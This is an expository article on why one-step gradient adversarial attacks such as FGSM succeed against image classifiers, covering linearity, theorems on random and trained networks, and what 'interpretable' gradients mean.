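# Adversarial attacks that succeed in one gradient step, and what they reveal about learned features

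## One-step attacks and what "interpretable" can mean

An adversarial attack makes a small change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Many attacks use the model's gradients to determine which direction to change each pixel. Some compute the gradient once and take a single step. Others take dozens of small steps and recompute the gradient after each, because the best direction may change along the way. Occasionally, one of these multi-step attacks succeeds on the first step.

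The success of one-step attacks suggests that the model is almost linear near the input. If so, its gradient might also show which features, or patterns in the data, the model has learned to respond to. Networks trained to resist attacks seem to support this idea, because people can often recognise objects in their gradients. Whether these claims hold depends on the definitions of "one step" and "interpretable", which both vary in the literature.

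### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. For an image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network with trained weights $\theta$ transforms $x$ layer by layer into a final vector of activations $h$, then uses $h$ to compute a score for each class, called a logit. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = w_c^\top h$, where $w_c$ is that class's row of weights. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie, and an attack has to push the input across one.

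The softmax function converts the logits into positive scores that sum to one, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when the correct class's score $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed data. An attack does the reverse: it keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$. For that it needs the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, which holds one derivative for each input value and so has the same shape as the image. Researchers often display it as a picture. They also take input gradients of a single logit, and the two pictures can differ, since for the cross-entropy

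$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c p_c \nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y .$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the logit gradient of the correct class. When the model is very confident and right, these two terms nearly cancel, so the loss gradient becomes tiny even though the gradient of the correct logit can be large.

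What makes the gradient useful to an attacker is the first-order approximation

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

which predicts the loss after a change $\delta$ from information at $x$ alone. Calculus guarantees it only for vanishingly small $\delta$. A model is locally linear around $x$ when the approximation stays close for every change the attack may make.

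### Budgets and adversarial examples

A norm measures the size of $\delta$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size an attack may use in that norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. An attack that spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 1.5 evenly over all 784 pixels changes each by only about 0.05, while the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows every pixel to change by 0.3.

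Stevinson and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input $x' = x + \delta$ within the budget on which the model's prediction differs from its prediction on $x$. This definition covers untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the prediction must change to a specific class the attacker chose. In both cases, a person must still give the picture the same correct label as before. No formula can check this condition, so researchers use a small budget as a proxy, which fails once $\epsilon$ is large enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

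### The update rules of FGSM and PGD

The standard one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down. To first order, the predicted rise in loss is $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the best choice is $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, for a total predicted rise of $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With $g = (0.5, -0.01, 0.2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the change is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$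 and the predicted rise is 0.071. The middle pixel contributes only 0.001 of that rise but moves as far as the others, so an FGSM perturbation loses the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the best first-order change is the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$, which preserves them.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with a target label $t$ and takes a step to reduce the loss, which gives $x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both forms and attributes the method's speed to its single backward pass. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

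Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of the same move:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ iterations ($t$ is unrelated to the target label), and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, it resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest allowed value. The only advantage over FGSM is that each step uses the gradient at the current point $x^{(t)}$, so the attack can change direction if the loss surface curves. The untargeted version increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name.

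Helland and VanHoudnos note in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* that FGSM is a single iteration of PGD without the projection. Apart from clipping, PGD's first iteration matches FGSM only if it starts at the original image $x$ and takes a step of $\alpha = \epsilon$. PGD usually runs with other settings. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, use 50 iterations with $\alpha = \epsilon/4$ and five restarts, so the first iteration uses a quarter of the budget. Many implementations also start from a random point inside the budget, so even the first gradient is not computed at $x$.

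Attacks of both kinds also serve as a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation changes the weights so that the loss stays low on the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner part and given the clean and the attacked input equal weight, while Mądry and colleagues use PGD and train on attacked inputs only. A robust model is one whose accuracy survives strong attacks within a stated budget. Surviving weak attacks proves less, because a model's gradients can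 mislead an attack while adversarial examples remain close by, a state known as gradient masking.

### Two ways to succeed in one step

Saying that a multi-step attack "worked in one step" may mean that the PGD run crossed a decision boundary at its first iteration, or that one step of the full size $\epsilon$ does as well as many small ones, measured by success rate or by the loss reached. Neither of these implies the other.

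Suppose a model is exactly linear around an image, and define the margin as the correct logit minus the largest other logit. If the margin is 1.2 and a full-budget step lowers it by 2.0, FGSM takes it to −0.8. PGD with $\alpha = \epsilon/4$ lowers the margin by 0.5 per iteration, to 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and then −0.8, so it crosses the decision boundary at the third iteration and uses the whole budget by the fourth. In this example, one full-budget step works as well as many small ones, although the first small step doesn't cross the boundary.

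A curved model might start with a margin of only 0.3. PGD's first small step lowers the margin to −0.2, so the attack succeeds. But the surface bends back, and further along the same line, at the edge of the budget, the margin is +0.4. FGSM steps straight to that edge, so it fails on this image. PGD's success on the first iteration shows only that a boundary was close by in the direction of the gradient, and gives no information about the rest of the region the budget allows.

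The first-iteration sense also depends on the step size $\alpha$, which the experimenter picks. Doubling $\alpha$ can make an attack that took two iterations succeed in one, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. Researchers studying adversarial robustness use it in at least three ways.

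"Interpretable" often means only that people recognise something in the gradient. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, describe the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks as "visually more interpretable", and later papers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients". Helland and VanHoudnos call the same phenomenon "human-recognizability" because "interpretability" suggests a model that explains its decisions openly to the user, and they find it unclear whether a picture of a gradient does that.

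A stricter meaning is that the gradient is a faithful explanation, one that correctly shows what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the answer, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation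 to be perfectly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged as a yes or no. How to measure those degrees is still an open problem. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Goodfellow and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, faithful but unreadable. For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM is exact and gives the most damaging change that the $\ell_\infty$ budget permits. They show this change for a model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and concede that a person would not readily see that it relates to either digit.

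A correctly computed input gradient accurately describes the slope of the loss or logit at one point. Most people who look at a gradient want to know something else, such as whether the model would still output "dog" if the ears were missing. Removing the ears is a large change to the image, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to its effect.

In the third meaning, a network is interpretable if its internal structure is simple enough to take apart. Lipton calls this family of ideas transparency. It includes simulatability (a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time) and decomposability (each part has an intuitive explanation). He separates both from after-the-fact explanations such as gradient pictures, and a network could have very readable gradients even if nobody could understand its internal structure. Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that adversarial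 training left a network's weights "more localized and interpretable" is closer to this meaning than to the other two.

### The argument from one step to understanding

With these distinctions in place, the reasoning that leads from one-step attacks to claims about learned features looks like this:

1. A gradient attack succeeds in one step, which shows that the model is locally linear.
2. Where a model is locally linear, its input gradient describes its behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input.
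3. In robust models, that gradient looks meaningful to people.
4. What people see in it are features that the model has learned and uses.
5. Robustness therefore makes a model easier to understand.

This argument is a reconstruction from the claims of different papers, and some of the researchers would not accept the others' claims. The first claim comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who treat the success of simple attacks that need little computation as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

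The idea that robustness makes models more interpretable predates the papers that emphasised it most. Goodfellow and colleagues made their remark about weights in 2014, and Helland and VanHoudnos cite a 2017 paper by Ross and Doshi-Velez that already used "interpretability" for recognisable gradients. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues, an MIT group that included Aleksander Mądry, tied the benefit to features. They wrote that robust models and their gradients are more interpretable because such models rely only on features that small perturbations cannot overturn. Mądry repeated the point in a set of slides, *Robustness and Interpretability*. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues extended it to the network's internal representations in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). In robust models, these representations seemed to them to use features that people can understand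 better.

The argument depends on ambiguities in "succeeds in one step" and "interpretable". Step 1 is plausible only if "succeeds in one step" has its full-budget sense, because an attack can succeed at the first iteration just because the boundary is nearby. The meaning of "interpretable" also changes between steps. Step 3 is about what people recognise, step 4 needs the gradient to be faithful, and step 5, on its most ambitious reading, is about simpler internals. Evidence for one of these does not support the next without further work.

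Step 3 also moves from ordinary networks, on which attacks succeed easily, to robust ones, on which attacks within the budget mostly fail. To connect the two, we have to look at loss instead of success rate and test whether a single full-budget step raises a robust network's loss about as much as fifty small steps do.

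## Why a single gradient step can be enough

Image classifiers trained without any defence often fail after one FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave so much like linear functions that a small push on every pixel, each in the direction given by the gradient, adds up to a large change in the output. This linearity hypothesis also explains why the attacker doesn't need to recompute the gradient along the way. When adversarial examples were first found, many researchers had suspected the opposite, that deep networks were too nonlinear, with erratic outputs between the training images.

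### How small changes add up in a linear model

A linear score $f(x) = w^\top x$ has the same gradient, the weight vector $w$, at every input. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top \delta$, and the largest possible shift depends on the norm that limits $\delta$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \|w\|_2 .$$

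Under an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation, the largest shift in a linear model's output is the budget $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The FGSM step, here $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, reaches the maximum for the $\ell_\infty$ limit. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$ give a shift of $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to any single pixel stays at $\epsilon$.

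A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Suppose every weight is either $+0.02$ or $-0.02$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each input value can then shift the score by only 0.00063. If all 3,072 changes have the right sign, the total shift is about 1.93. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.035. Every value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned step has about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the effect.

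The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with noise added to each pixel, either $\pm\epsilon$ at random or a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, compared with 89.4% on a network trained without noise.

Whether a shift of 1.93 changes the model's answer depends on the size of the original score. Suppose two exactly linear models have equally large gradients, and the input values are centred on zero, each $+0.25$ or $-0.25$. In the first model, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, so the score is a sum of terms with random signs. Its standard deviation is about 0.28, and the aligned step easily reverses the score's sign. In the second, every weight has the same sign as its input value, so the score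 is 15.4 and the same step only lowers it to 13.4.

So linearity and many inputs are not enough. The score must also be much smaller than the largest score possible for a gradient and input vector of those lengths, or $|f(x)| \ll \|\nabla f(x)\| \, \|x\|$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, note that a linear function with a randomly chosen direction almost always meets this condition when there are many inputs, but a trained model might not.

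### The evidence from FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues had two reasons to think that the linear case carries over to neural networks. The first was that engineers design networks to behave almost linearly. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. Engineers prefer such units because they make networks easier to train. Even when they use the S-shaped sigmoid function, they tune the network to stay mostly on the nearly straight part of the curve.

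The other reason was that FGSM worked. On the linear model that told 3s from 7s, an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images with a budget of 0.1.

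These success rates are for a step of the full budget, so they show that the score rarely reverses direction before the edge of the budget. They are much weaker evidence that the score changes linearly along the way, because a score that changed at only half the predicted rate would still cross the decision boundary if the boundary were close enough. The rates also don't explain why the gradient is so large compared with the score. To explain that, theorists studied networks with random weights, where they could calculate both.

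### A network with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell \, \psi(w_\ell^\top x),$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden neurons (the width), $\psi$ is the activation function and $d$ is the number of inputs. Each weight vector $w_\ell$ has $d$ independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$, which makes its length about 1. Each output weight $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The sign of $f(x)$ is the prediction. This is roughly the state of a network just before training starts.

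The proof depends on the sizes of the output, the gradient and the curvature.

- **Output.** Each $w_\ell^\top x$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The sum adds $k$ terms of ordinary size with random signs, so it is of order $\sqrt{k}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ leaves an output of order 1.
- **Gradient.** The gradient is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell \psi'(w_\ell^\top x)$. It adds $k$ vectors of length about 1 with random signs, so its length is also of order 1.
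- **Curvature.** The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, determines how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the curvature is only about $1/d$. The attack needs a bound for all directions at once, and the worst of them can be about $\sqrt{d}$ times more curved. The norm of the Hessian is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

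With $d = 3{,}072$, the input has length about 55. The output and the gradient are both of order 1, so a step of length around 1 should be enough to reverse the sign. Over that distance the gradient changes by only about 0.02, again up to logarithms, so the function is almost linear. Bubeck and colleagues find the same near-linearity for every move much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. The function may be very complicated over distances comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, but the attack's step is much shorter than that.

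Their Lemma 1 turns this picture into an inequality. It considers a step along the gradient whose length would change a linear function by exactly $\eta$, and bounds the error for a function that is not linear:

$$\Big| f\Big(x + \tfrac{\eta}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \nabla f(x)\Big) - \big(f(x) + \eta\big) \Big| \;\le\; |\eta| \sup_{\|\delta\| \le |\eta| / \|\nabla f(x)\|} \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} .$$

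The fraction on the right is the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. We can prove the bound by adding up the slope of $f$ along the step. The slope starts at $\eta$ and can depart from it only as far as the gradient changes. For example, if $f(x) = 0.8$ and $\eta = -1.6$, a linear function would end at $-0.8$. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length, the true value lies between $-0.96$ and $-0.64$, so the prediction flips.

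Theorem 1 applies this to smooth activation functions, meaning that neither the function nor its derivative changes too fast. With probability at least $1 - \gamma$, one gradient step of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ reverses the sign of the output. This requires the width $k$ to exceed a constant times $\log^3(1/\gamma)$ and $d$ to exceed a constant times $\log(k/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma)$. The second condition keeps the width below an exponential function of $d$.

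Theorem 2 gives the same conclusion for ReLU, with stricter conditions. The width must be at least a constant times $d \log^2 d$, and it must stay well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

ReLU needs its own proof because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the Hessian bound does not apply. A step of ordinary length still leaves most of the gradient unchanged, because with 3,072 inputs, a given perturbation of length 1 has at most about a 7% chance of switching any one neuron on or off.

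The hard part is covering every possible perturbation at once. The usual method is to check a fine grid of perturbations and argue that the gradient changes little between neighbouring points. This works for smooth functions, but the gradient of a ReLU network can jump however fine the grid is. Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that can switch on or off between neighbouring points. With high probability there are at most $4d$ of them, and together they change the gradient by about $\sqrt{d/k}$, up to logarithmic factors. This change is negligible only if the width $k$ is much larger than $d$, so the theorem requires a minimum width.

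Up to constants, the step's length is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, or 1.8% when $d = 3{,}072$. The constants matter because if they all equal 1 and $\gamma$ is as large as 0.37, the conditions of Theorem 2 contradict each other at $d = 3{,}072$, and no width would satisfy them unless $d$ exceeded two million. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so evidence that it is relevant at practical sizes has to come from experiments.

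Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks on 100 inputs each, looking for the smallest multiple of the gradient that changed the sign of the output. In networks with one hidden layer, they found one for every input when the input dimension $d$ and the hidden width $k$ were both above 50. But the search allowed multiples up to 20, which in a ReLU network with $d = 50$ permits a step longer than the input itself. The average step needed is more informative. It stayed about the same as $d$ grew, so it shrank relative to the length of the input, as predicted.

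### Deeper and wider networks

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. Their networks have no bias terms (constants that a neuron adds to its input), which makes the third condition from the linear case easy to explain. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$ exactly. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction relative to the input. The inner product of two vectors in unrelated directions is typically smaller than the product of their lengths by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, so the score $f(x)$ is small compared with $\|\nabla f(x)\| \, \|x\|$.

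It was harder to show that the gradient stays nearly constant after passing through several layers. Their proof divides the network at its narrowest layers, because these determine how many dimensions a small ball of inputs can occupy in later layers. The resulting step has a relative size of at most $c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$, where $\delta$ is now the probability of failure and $c$ grows exponentially with the number of layers. The widths may differ considerably, but the smallest must exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest. In the proof this power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, a condition no real network could meet unless the unspecified constants were tiny. The evidence for networks of realistic size is therefore again experimental. Bubeck and colleagues tested networks with up to six hidden layers and again flipped the output for every input once the network was large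 enough, though the size required seemed to grow with depth.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width. Their theorem holds however fast the width grows, which rules out the possibility that an exponentially wide network is safer than a merely wide one. It also covers the infinite-width limit, which theorists often use to model very wide networks, and allows almost any continuous activation function whose derivative doesn't grow faster than a polynomial.

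Montanari and Wu achieved this by showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. Earlier proofs had established the stronger result that it is nearly linear in every direction around $x$. Even the weaker result is difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. They therefore split the weight matrix into the part that acts on $x$ and the part that acts on everything perpendicular to it. These parts are independent for Gaussian weights, so one can fix the first and treat the second as freshly drawn. Their proof requires a slightly longer step, whose relative size is $1/\sqrt{d}$ multiplied by a factor that must grow with $d$, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

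The calculation also shows that the gradient's entries are close to independent Gaussian values. This connects these theorems, which are all stated for $\ell_2$ steps, to FGSM. A gradient of length 1 with such entries has an $\ell_1$ norm of about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for 3,072 inputs. A sign step of 0.023 per input therefore shifts the score by about 1, by the dual-norm identity, when the inputs have a typical size of 1.

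Bubeck and colleagues had left two ranges of width open for ReLU networks, those close to $d$ and those exponential in $d$. Montanari and Wu's theorem covers both, provided the width grows with $d$. The effect of depth remains unclear. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows like a polynomial in $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same answer. Montanari and Wu object that this case is special. A deep random network that gives each answer to a fair share of inputs must still have adversarial examples, because in high dimensions most points lie close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts. But they expect the network's surface to become rougher with depth, so a single gradient step may no longer find these examples.

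Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) report in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance from the original input than necessary and without a way to find them. They prove that a single gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, succeeds with probability at least 95%. No attack could succeed with a much smaller step, since even a random linear function requires one of that order.

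The proof again bounds the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient. If the output is at most $a$, the gradient's length is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ nearby, then moving a distance of $2a/C$ against the gradient lowers the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign. The theorem holds for smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLU. It assumes that the number of channels (the values stored at each position) does not increase much from one layer to the next, but image networks commonly go from three colour channels to 64 or more in their first layer.

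### The argument from untrained networks

All these networks are untrained, with random weights that no data has influenced. Yet one small gradient step changes their answer almost every time. Success here means only that the answer changes, because an untrained network has no correct answer to move away from.

In the settings the theorems cover, a one-step attack is almost certain to succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so its success on a trained network is hardly evidence that the network has learned any features. Success may still be evidence of local linearity, which the proofs rely on. But random weights in high dimensions can make a network locally linear, and the gradient then accurately describes a network that has learned no features.

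A universal perturbation, one that works on many inputs, can exist even if the network does not rely on a common pattern in the data. Bubeck and colleagues note that for their random ReLU networks, a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ would work as well as a step along the gradient. That direction does not depend on the input, so these networks have a universal perturbation before any training.

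### Whether trained networks are different

Training changes the weights, so a trained network is no longer a typical random one, and a theorem about "most" networks need not apply to it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, raise this objection to the random-weight results, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Training aligns the weights with the data, which could make the scores too large for a small step to reverse, as the example of the two linear models shows.

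*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies networks whose weights barely move during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. In very wide networks, training can succeed even if no neuron's weight vector moves further than $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ from its random starting point, where $m$ is the width and $C_0$ a constant. With $m = 100{,}000$, $C_0 = 10$ and 784 inputs, each vector moves by at most about 0.03, while its length is about 28. The network can still learn because the small moves add up. Each neuron can change the output by $C_0/m$, so together they can change it by $C_0$, which is large compared with an initial output of around 1.

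For two-layer ReLU networks in this regime, Wang and colleagues prove that a single gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt{d}$ still flips the prediction. The changes in the weights can shift the output by at most a constant and switch only about $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ neurons, so the gradient keeps its length and stays nearly constant around the input. With high probability, the result holds simultaneously for all weights within the allowed distance, so it applies whatever training method produced them, including adversarial training.

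In tests on images of the digits 0 and 1, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, every trained network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction followed the predicted $1/\sqrt{d}$ pattern, but with a constant other than 1. In a second experiment, which used adversarial training, accuracy under PGD collapsed at a perturbation of about $5/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. For 784 pixels, that is 18% of the length, compared with 3.6% for $1/\sqrt{d}$.

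The experiments also partly support the reply. The further the weights could move during training, the larger the step an attack needed. Adversarial training that could move the weights beyond about $25/\sqrt{m}$ produced networks that fully resisted PGD at a perturbation size of 0.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. So trained networks need not be as vulnerable as random ones. But these results don't support drawing conclusions about learned features from an attack's success, since a lazy network that classifies digits almost perfectly and a random network that can't classify them both fail after one step.

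Vardi and colleagues prove a result that doesn't depend on the weights staying near their starting values. They consider two-layer ReLU networks trained until the loss approaches zero, in the idealised case of infinitely small training steps. Such training is known to favour weights that satisfy the optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues show that this tendency can produce fragile networks even where robust ones exist.

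The simplest example has $d$ training points, each at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin along its own axis, with half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. One network has a neuron for each point, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron's input well below its kink at all the other points. No perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$ (27.7 for $d = 3{,}072$) changes this network's answer. A second network has no biases and weights half as large, so it does better by the standard that training favours. But each point lies exactly at the kink of every neuron except its own, so a slight push can activate all the neurons of the opposite class together. A perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to change the answer, however large $d$ is.

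A single gradient step can fail even against a fragile network, as the second network shows. At a training point, all neurons but one are exactly at the kink of the ReLU, where software usually sets the derivative to 0. Only the point's own neuron therefore contributes to the gradient, and a step against this gradient shrinks the input towards zero without ever reaching the other class. If the attacker first moves the point by a tiny random amount, about half of the other neurons become active, and one gradient step of length about 3 is then enough to reach the other class.

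In the general theorem, the perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. Adding or subtracting this one perturbation, depending on the class, flips the classification of every training example, for every network that training could converge to. If there are about $d$ nearly perpendicular training points, its relative length is again about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For random points, the theorem allows only about $\sqrt{d}$ of them, and the relative length is then around $d^{-1/4}$, or 13% for 3,072 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, because it has 50,000 training images of that size and they are far from perpendicular. An extension requires the conditions only for the training points with the lowest score, but Vardi and colleagues found that these made up at least 92%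 of the data in their experiments.

In a random network, the direction that changes the answer comes from the random weights, whereas in some trained networks such a direction comes from the training data and is roughly the difference between the two classes. The direction of an attack could therefore tell us something about what a network has learned, even though the attack's success does not.

However, a network can store information about its training data without learning a feature that would help with new images. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points, giving each point one of two labels with equal probability, so there was no pattern to learn and the networks could only memorise the labels. A single small perturbation built from the training set still flipped the classification of every point whose score was close to the lowest, even in runs with far more training points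 than the theorem allows.

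## When one step fails, and what comparing it with many steps shows

The proofs for random networks depend on the gradient hardly changing over the length of the attack's step. Training can destroy this property. In some trained networks, the loss curves so sharply near the data that one full step rarely changes the network's answer, while fifty small steps change it almost every time. Researchers test how far they can trust a gradient by measuring the error of its linear prediction or by comparing one-step with multi-step attacks.

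### The error of the linear prediction

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its first-order approximation. If $L(x)$ is the loss at $x$ with the weights and label fixed, the local linearity error is

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \big| .$$

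This is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget. It is zero for an exactly linear loss. Qin and colleagues use it to bound the damage an attack can do. For every allowed $\delta$,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x) .$$

The proof splits the change in loss into the linear term $\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)$ and a remainder. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the remainder is at most $\gamma$ in absolute value by definition, so a model is safe if both terms are small. A small $\gamma$ alone is not enough, because an exactly linear model with a large gradient has $\gamma = 0$ and is still fragile.

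The definition also limits how much a multi-step attack can gain over FGSM. Of all allowed changes, FGSM's has the largest predicted rise in loss, $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Its actual rise is at most $\gamma$ below that prediction, and no other allowed change can exceed the prediction by more than $\gamma$. FGSM's loss is therefore within $2\gamma$ of the highest loss possible within the budget. For example, if PGD reaches a loss 3 higher than FGSM does, $\gamma$ must be at least 1.5.

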